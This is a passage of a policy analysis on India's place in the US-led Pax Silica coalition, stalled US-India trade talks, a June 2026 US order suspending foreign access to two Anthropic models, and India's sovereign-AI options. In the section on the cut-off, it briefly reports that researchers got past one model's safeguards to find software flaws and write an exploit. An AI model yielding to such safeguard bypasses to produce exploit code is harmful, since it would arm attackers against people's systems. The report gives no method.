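Even the tariff cut was slow to arrive. Morgan Lewis' *US-India Trade Deal Cuts Tariffs, Eases Tensions* (2026) notes that US customs officials dropped the oil penalty but kept charging the 25 percent reciprocal rate.

### What Pax Silica's members undertake

The United States launched the Pax Silica coalition in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. This growth makes it harder to see the members as a small group with privileged access to chips.

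The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a short statement of intent. Its signatories "recognize", "encourage" and "believe", but set no deadlines, budgets or penalties. They want to cooperate across the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and the most advanced models, and to reduce "excessive dependencies", though the text does not name China.

In one of the two passages that matter most for India, the signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. Bhandari calls this a reversal of the diffusion rule and says it has no licensing requirement so far. He is right about the change of tone, but the Commerce Department sets American licensing rules, and an Indian company that was refused a chip could not use the declaration to challenge the refusal.

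In the other passage, the signatories "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" for protecting sensitive technology. Because the policies are "respective," India can enforce its own SCOMET list and claim to be cooperating without adopting American controls on Russia or Iran.

On the day India joined the US-led coalition, India and the United States issued a bilateral AI statement, which Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026) reproduces. The wording is soft on computing power, where the two sides "intend to work together" on data centre investment and access to processors. It is firmest on regulation, where both "pledge to adopt and mainstream regulatory regimes" that promote innovation and investment. The governments also declared that the free world risks more from failing to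 lead in AI than from the technology's advance. India thus made a clearer promise about its own regulation than it received about American chips, though its promise is vague enough to fit most laws an Indian government might pass.

### Why India joined ten weeks late

India did not take part in the December launch, and some Indians worried that their country had missed a chance to shape chip supply chains. In January 2026 the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said that the United States would invite India. India signed on 20 February, the last day of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

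The delay seems to have had more to do with India's relations with Washington than with its chip industry, since only the relations changed much between December and February. India signed two weeks after Trump lifted the oil tariff, and the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) treated the signing as a reset after the quarrel over oil and trade. That timing makes it hard to accept in full the December claim by Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the initiative, that supply-chain talks with India were separate from trade talks. India's having little to contribute to a coalition of chip powers may also have played a part. Bhandari rates it as modest in nearly every part of the American AI "stack", and ThePrint's columnist Desai notes that it makes no cutting-edge chips at scale.

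The Indian foreign ministry gave practical reasons for signing. In a social media post reported in News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026), it cited resilient supply chains, critical minerals, "trusted compute" and new AI technology. It described the signing as a milestone in relations with Washington and did not mention China.

### Reactions to Indian membership

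Mohan was the most enthusiastic of the analysts. He called the two February documents a turning point and argued that stable access to materials and to American AI had become essential to India's plans to spread the technology. He also credited Trump with "effectively upgrading India" from Tier 2, but Trump's repeal of the diffusion rule had removed every country from Tier 2 nine months earlier, so India did not need Pax Silica to leave it.

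Bhandari welcomed the declaration but advised readers to "hold our applause" until the governments had worked out the details. He expects India to keep hedging against a crippling dependence on American technology. He thinks Washington should avoid coercion, or at least assure buyers that it will not arbitrarily withdraw the technology they adopt. Neither document signed in February contains such an assurance.

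ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* welcomed the launch as a strong sign that the Trump administration was grappling with coercive dependencies, though its title indicates that the launch would not be enough. ORF America's *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation*, from mid-2026, credits India's tax breaks, subsidies and improved energy supply with helping several projects. New Delhi could have made those improvements without joining a coalition.

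Desai gave the fullest warning in *India must remain strategically autonomous in the Pax Silica framework*, a brief for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii. Desai wants India to stay in Pax Silica but sees a risk of a "subcontractor trap", in which India supplies data, talent and customers while Western companies keep the designs, the advanced plants and the intellectual property. Desai's remedy is "networked strategic autonomy", which means using membership to build Indian capability while adding other partners and keeping control of export rules and data law.

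The subcontractor warning is persuasive, because SCSP recommends something close to that division of labour. Other parts of the brief attribute too much to Pax Silica. Desai worries about cross-border data flows and a "collaborative monitoring framework" that might expose India's power grid, but the declaration provides for neither. Desai also describes a "compliance trap", in which an Indian company obeys SCOMET and still breaks American law. That risk is real, but it comes from using American chips, whose re-export Washington already controls, so an Indian data centre with Nvidia chips would face it even if India had never signed.

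### Which commitments India accepted

Of the four kinds of alignment, India had fully accepted only the easiest by spring 2026.

| Commitment | India's position by spring 2026 | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a forum | Signed the Pax Silica Declaration | Done, but the text is not binding |
| Buying US technology | Intends to buy more, including GPUs | Intention in an unsigned trade deal |
| Excluding Chinese suppliers | Supports reducing "excessive dependencies" | No country or product named |
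| Enforcing US controls on third countries | Agreed to cooperate on export controls; stopping Russian oil imports, by Trump's account | No procedure for export controls; US monitoring of oil |

Excluding Chinese suppliers would be expensive for India because its electronics industry uses Chinese parts throughout. Bhandari expects that Indian companies building AI infrastructure may choose cheap Chinese hardware even when their government prefers local equipment. He thinks that if India did bar Chinese companies from its AI supply chains, it would do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei, and not at Washington's request. He sees an opening for domestic firms in power equipment, where some Indian makers of backup power supplies and switchgear already rank among the world's ten largest.

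The trade framework could discourage the use of Chinese inputs more than Pax Silica does. The two governments agreed to write rules of origin, which determine how much of a product must come from a country before it qualifies for a lower tariff. Bhandari considers the wording in India's deal arguably the strictest in Trump's recent deals and expects it to help India's reputation as a trustworthy partner. But Indian exporters could lose the lower rate on goods they assemble mainly from Chinese components.

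The oil commitment is the most surprising item, because India had refused for years to help enforce American policy against Russia. If Trump's account is accurate, six months of tariffs changed India's position on Russian oil more than two years of iCET meetings did.

### A trade agreement still unsigned

On 20 February, the day India joined Pax Silica, the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Trump had used that law for the reciprocal tariff and the oil penalty. The ruling removed the legal basis for the 18 percent rate India had just negotiated and for the duty Trump had threatened to restore.

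Washington then looked for other legal powers. In March the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened investigations into 16 economies under Section 301, an older law against unfair trade practices. The Hitavada's *US proposes 25% tariffs on India 17 per cent if trade deal* (2026) reports that on 25 November the USTR proposed a 25 percent tariff on Indian goods, falling to 17 percent if India concludes a trade deal. Public hearings are set for 25 January 2027. The New Indian Express' *25% proposed US tariffs* (2026) reports that India rejected the charge of excess industrial capacity and said it wanted an early agreement.

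Pax Silica membership did not spare India from this. Japan and South Korea, which are also members, would pay a proposed 15 percent including standard duties, as would Taiwan and Switzerland. The USTR also complained that India's surpluses in goods such as steel, medicines and information technology equipment showed "dependencies on Indian manufacturing". Washington was using Pax Silica to encourage India to make more of the hardware that the world buys from China, while its trade office was treating India's surpluses in similar goods as a reason for tariffs.

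Goyal blamed the delay on changes in American law and policy. In Times of Oman's *India-US trade deal finalised multiple times but changing US policies delayed progress* (2026), he says he finalised the deal more than once and then had to "recraft the entire agreement". He wanted India to face a lower tariff than competitors such as Vietnam and Bangladesh, whatever the absolute figure. Meanwhile, India's exports to the United States rose 14.5 percent from a year earlier to $59.5 billion in April–October 2026.

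American and Indian negotiators met again in New Delhi from 30 November to 2 December. IANS's *India, US conclude fresh round of trade deal talks (Lead)* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry described the agreement as at an advanced stage and that Modi was expected in Florida later in December for the G20 summit. Four days after the talks ended, Goyal was still promising to finalise "a good first tranche" soon, according to IANS's *India, US poised to finalise first tranche of bilateral trade pact* (2026).

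## The US cut-off of AI models and the case for Indian ones, June to December 2026

On 12 June 2026, four months after India joined Pax Silica, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the newest models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, and Indian companies and citizens lost access overnight. Access returned on 1 July. The episode gave Indian advocates their clearest example yet of the need for sovereign AI, meaning models and computing capacity that a country can keep using without another government's permission.

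### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying system, but Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defending computer networks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 pm in Washington. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for Americans too.

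The government's letter did not detail its security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. If so, the order did very little to keep foreign attackers from getting these capabilities.

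US officials said less in public. On 26 June they cleared Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". They lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the reported technique. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

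Washington did not aim the order at India, and the immediate harm there was probably small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. A similar order against an established model would hurt far more. Anthropic announced that Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, has agreed to give Claude to 50,000 employees and to build products on it for banks, hospitals and governments. If Washington barred foreign nationals from using Claude, the company would be unable to serve its own clients.

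### Why a model is easier to withdraw than a chip

The chip limits of January 2025 would have restricted India's future purchases, but chips already installed in Indian data centres would have kept working, giving their owners months or years to adjust. A customer who uses Claude over the internet loses it as soon as the supplier cuts off access.

Even the AI diffusion rule had not restricted that kind of use. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the June order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. In June, Washington could not shut out foreigners without also shutting out American customers, which gave it a reason to settle quickly. With nationality checks in place, the next order would disrupt Americans less, so Washington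 would have less reason to settle and Indians would be worse off.

Buying from several American companies protects India against an order aimed at one of them, as this one was, but not against an order covering the whole American industry.

### What the American assurance is worth

Indian officials raised the cut-off in late June at a Pax Silica summit in Washington. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, led the delegation. He told the South China Morning Post that American officials had mentioned an understanding that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'*). He added, "I think that was an assurance."

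No text of the assurance has been published, so nobody outside the talks can tell which technologies it covers or whether it has an exception for national security. That exception would matter most, because national security was the basis for the June order. When Krishnan spoke on 25 June, both models were still unavailable. The next day, Washington restored access to Mythos 5, starting with American organisations.

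The promise also covers technology only "once it is provided", which leaves Washington free not to provide it. Krishnan told Seth that the Americans were considering a review of some models before release, and Lutnick's word "approve" suggests that some such review had already begun. Reviews before release should make sudden withdrawals rarer, but Indians might get the strongest models late or not at all.

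The assurance still has some diplomatic value, since Washington wants India in its coalition and would undermine that goal by breaking its word. A written assurance could do more, for example by guaranteeing a notice period or letting existing customers keep using a model while officials investigate. Four months after Bhandari called for such an assurance, India had only a spoken one.

### The IndiaAI Mission's record

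Indian founders and industry leaders responded to the cut-off by calling for sovereign AI. Their proposals included a fund of ₹500 billion a year, nearly five times the entire budget of the IndiaAI Mission, which also funds Indian models. The cabinet approved ₹10,372 crore (about ₹104 billion, or $1.3 billion by the Carnegie Endowment's conversion) for the Mission in March 2024, with nearly half of it for computing.

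The Mission set out to assemble 10,000 GPUs and had about 38,000 by late 2025, according to *Build, Not Buy* (Bhandari, 2026). This is still modest by industry standards. If all of them were Nvidia B200s, at about 1.8 kilowatts each, they would draw some 70 megawatts, or 7 percent of the power of the gigawatt-scale campus Google plans in Visakhapatnam.

Its record on models is weaker. In February 2026, Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up that the Mission supports, presented a 105-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch on Nvidia chips. But *Hyperscaler Heaven*, an October 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, finds that India's attempts to build frontier models from scratch have "run into walls", and that this makes Chinese models attractive as a starting point.

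The study also finds that India's computing capacity is severely underused at home, even at subsidised rates. This seems to conflict with Bhandari's view from February that computing power is the main constraint on Indian AI. Both could be right if a few laboratories need thousands of chips at once while most Indian companies have little use for them. In that case, spending a ₹500 billion fund mainly on GPUs would leave more of them idle. Researchers, training data and government contracts for Indian models look like better uses of the money.

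### Four ways to get a model

India has four broad options, which it can combine.

| Option | Cost to India | Capability | What a foreign government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| American models over the internet | Usage fees | Highest | The model itself, overnight |
| Indian models trained from scratch | Highest: chips, data and researchers | Well behind the frontier | Supplies of new chips |
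| Open-weight models run in India | Moderate: chips to run them, engineers to adapt them | Some months behind for the best, which are Chinese | New chips and future versions |
| Joint work with France or others | Shared | Depends on the partner | New chips, and the partner's contribution |

An Indian model trained on Nvidia chips removes the dependence on US models that caused the trouble in June, but not the dependence on US chips that worried Indians in January 2025. This is still a real gain, because Sarvam can run a trained model for years on chips already in India, whatever Washington decides. A chip embargo would not hurt until India needed to train a successor or serve many more users.

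Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to copy, offer the same protection much more cheaply. No government can recall a copy that an Indian company has downloaded and runs on its own servers. Running the model locally also keeps Indian data from the developer, though the company still has to test the model for political bias and hidden flaws.

Indian companies that rely on Chinese models could lose access to new versions. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. For now, these terms keep Chinese models available to India as a hedge. But Beijing could tighten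 the licensing in a dispute with India, as it did with rare earths in its dispute with Washington. Indian companies would then keep the models they had but fall further behind each month.

France is the most natural partner for joint work. Modi and President Emmanuel Macron co-chaired an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and in May of that year Sarvam released a model built on an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. A French partner would share the cost and is less likely than the United States or China to threaten to cut off access. But Mistral also relies on Nvidia chips, so the partnership would not reduce India's dependence on American hardware.

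To protect itself against another cut-off like the one in June, India needs a model that is already installed and tested and can keep banks, hospitals and ministries working for a few weeks or months, even if it is not as good as Fable 5. An adapted open-weight model could do that for a small fraction of ₹500 billion a year. The case for training a model from scratch therefore depends on other benefits, such as skilled researchers, better handling of Indian languages and protection in case nobody publishes good open-weight models in the future.

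### "Build, Not Buy" and the case for applications

Bhandari's July 2026 article for Carnegie India extends the argument to computing hardware. He observes that most of the government's AI papers since 2025 treat computing power as something to procure rather than build. He contrasts the IndiaAI Mission with the India Semiconductor Mission, which brought in a small team of industry experts, published little and got factories started. Micron's plant in Gujarat and a Tata packaging plant in Assam were close to commercial-scale production, and Tata had signed a memorandum with ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, for its chip plant at Dholera. Bhandari wants India to ask what the world needs from it, not only which applications it can build on others' infrastructure.

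The June cut-off strengthens this argument, because a country that makes parts others need has something to withhold in return. The semiconductor comparison is less convincing, because attracting an experienced manufacturer with a large subsidy is easier than creating a frontier AI laboratory. Public money was to cover about 70 percent of the cost of Micron's plant. None of these plants will make AI processors, either.

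Nandan Nilekani, the Infosys co-founder who led the creation of India's digital identity system, has argued the opposite: that India need not spend billions on its own large language models, because the barrier to entry is falling, and should concentrate on putting AI to use. This would use the country's existing strengths, since Indian IT companies already install software for businesses around the world, and Rhodium Group says they have a cost advantage in the engineers who adapt AI to a client's needs.

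Nilekani's approach looked safer before June 2026, because applications stop working when the model they depend on becomes unavailable. Developers can reduce this risk by designing each application to work with several models, at least one of them running in India. With that precaution, he and Bhandari disagree less than their slogans suggest. Nilekani doubts the value of training giant models, while Bhandari's main complaint is about hardware. India could follow both by building applications on open-weight models and spending its industrial subsidies on parts of the AI supply chain.

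### Can India be neutral?

Rhodium counts over $300 billion in commitments to Indian data centres in a year and expects operating capacity to at least triple within three years. India attracts the money with a 20-year tax holiday, cheap construction and state subsidies. The Core, an Indian business outlet, lists $17.5 billion from Microsoft over four years, $12.7 billion from Amazon's cloud division through 2030 and $100 billion from the Adani Group by 2035.

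These are promises, some for a decade ahead, and builders face obstacles. A typical project needs 30 to 40 approvals. In the second quarter of 2026, India wasted 11 percent of its solar generation because the grid could not carry it. Rhodium also expects local opposition to grow, since state governments justified their subsidies with jobs that data centres will not create.

Because Indian demand is weak, the new data centres will mostly serve foreign customers of global cloud companies. Rhodium Group concludes from this that a country that hosts foreign computers, uses foreign models and sells AI services to foreign companies "cannot be neutral in this geopolitical climate".

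This is largely right about India's computing industry. Rhodium expects Chinese developers to want India's spare data-centre capacity, and gaps in US export controls still let them rent it. If Washington told the data centres' owners to stop renting American chips to these developers, New Delhi could object but could hardly keep the business going. Many of the owners would be American companies, bound by American law, and Indian owners would need Washington's goodwill for their next order of chips.

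The claim is weaker as an argument about foreign policy. Strategic autonomy has never required India to keep an equal distance from every country, and India can host Microsoft's computers while buying Russian weapons and downloading Chinese models. Rhodium reports that Indian factories rely on Chinese inputs and that Indian developers are drawn to Chinese models, which shows how much room India still has to choose its partners.

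The United States also depends on India. According to the study, it has more demand for computing than it can meet at home and wants to spread its AI abroad before China can offer a complete alternative. India can therefore bargain. Rhodium expects New Delhi to insist on reliable access to frontier models, tariffs stable enough for companies to invest, and a strategic role in allied production. By early December, India had an unwritten assurance of access to the models, Washington had just proposed a new 25 percent tariff, and working groups were still discussing India's role in production.

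### The San Francisco Declaration

India signed a second Pax Silica text on 15 November 2026, at a San Francisco meeting convened by Helberg of the US State Department. India had missed the coalition's launch in 2025, but was among the first ten signatories of this text. The other nine were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*.

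The San Francisco Declaration goes further than the Pax Silica Declaration that India signed in February, because it defines what the members should protect. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), this covers sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that could give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect both, and propose five working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

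The declaration is not legally binding and guarantees India little. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it creates no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty-type obligations. Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out that the text includes no investment for India, no contracts and no automatic access to controlled technology. The text also does not list forbidden suppliers. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or officials had spent.

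On the June cut-off, the signatories mention the importance of mutually beneficial access to new technology but do not promise to maintain it. Their definition of sensitive technology may even help Washington justify another cut-off, since it includes software that hostile actors could use for military or intelligence purposes. US officials could describe a model like Mythos 5 that way.

The signatories call themselves "aligned partners", although India's government prefers to speak of multi-alignment. They do not name China, but Chinese state media took the text as hostile. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the ten countries of forming an exclusive circle and blockading the AI supply chain. China may therefore punish India for signing. Rhodium says Beijing is already obstructing India's efforts to move manufacturing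 away from China and could do more.

India's harder decisions will come in the working groups. Each member still enforces its own policies, as under the February text. But if the group on security and resilience drafts a common list of technologies or untrustworthy buyers, India will have to adopt it, negotiate exceptions or refuse in front of the partners whose chips and models it wants.
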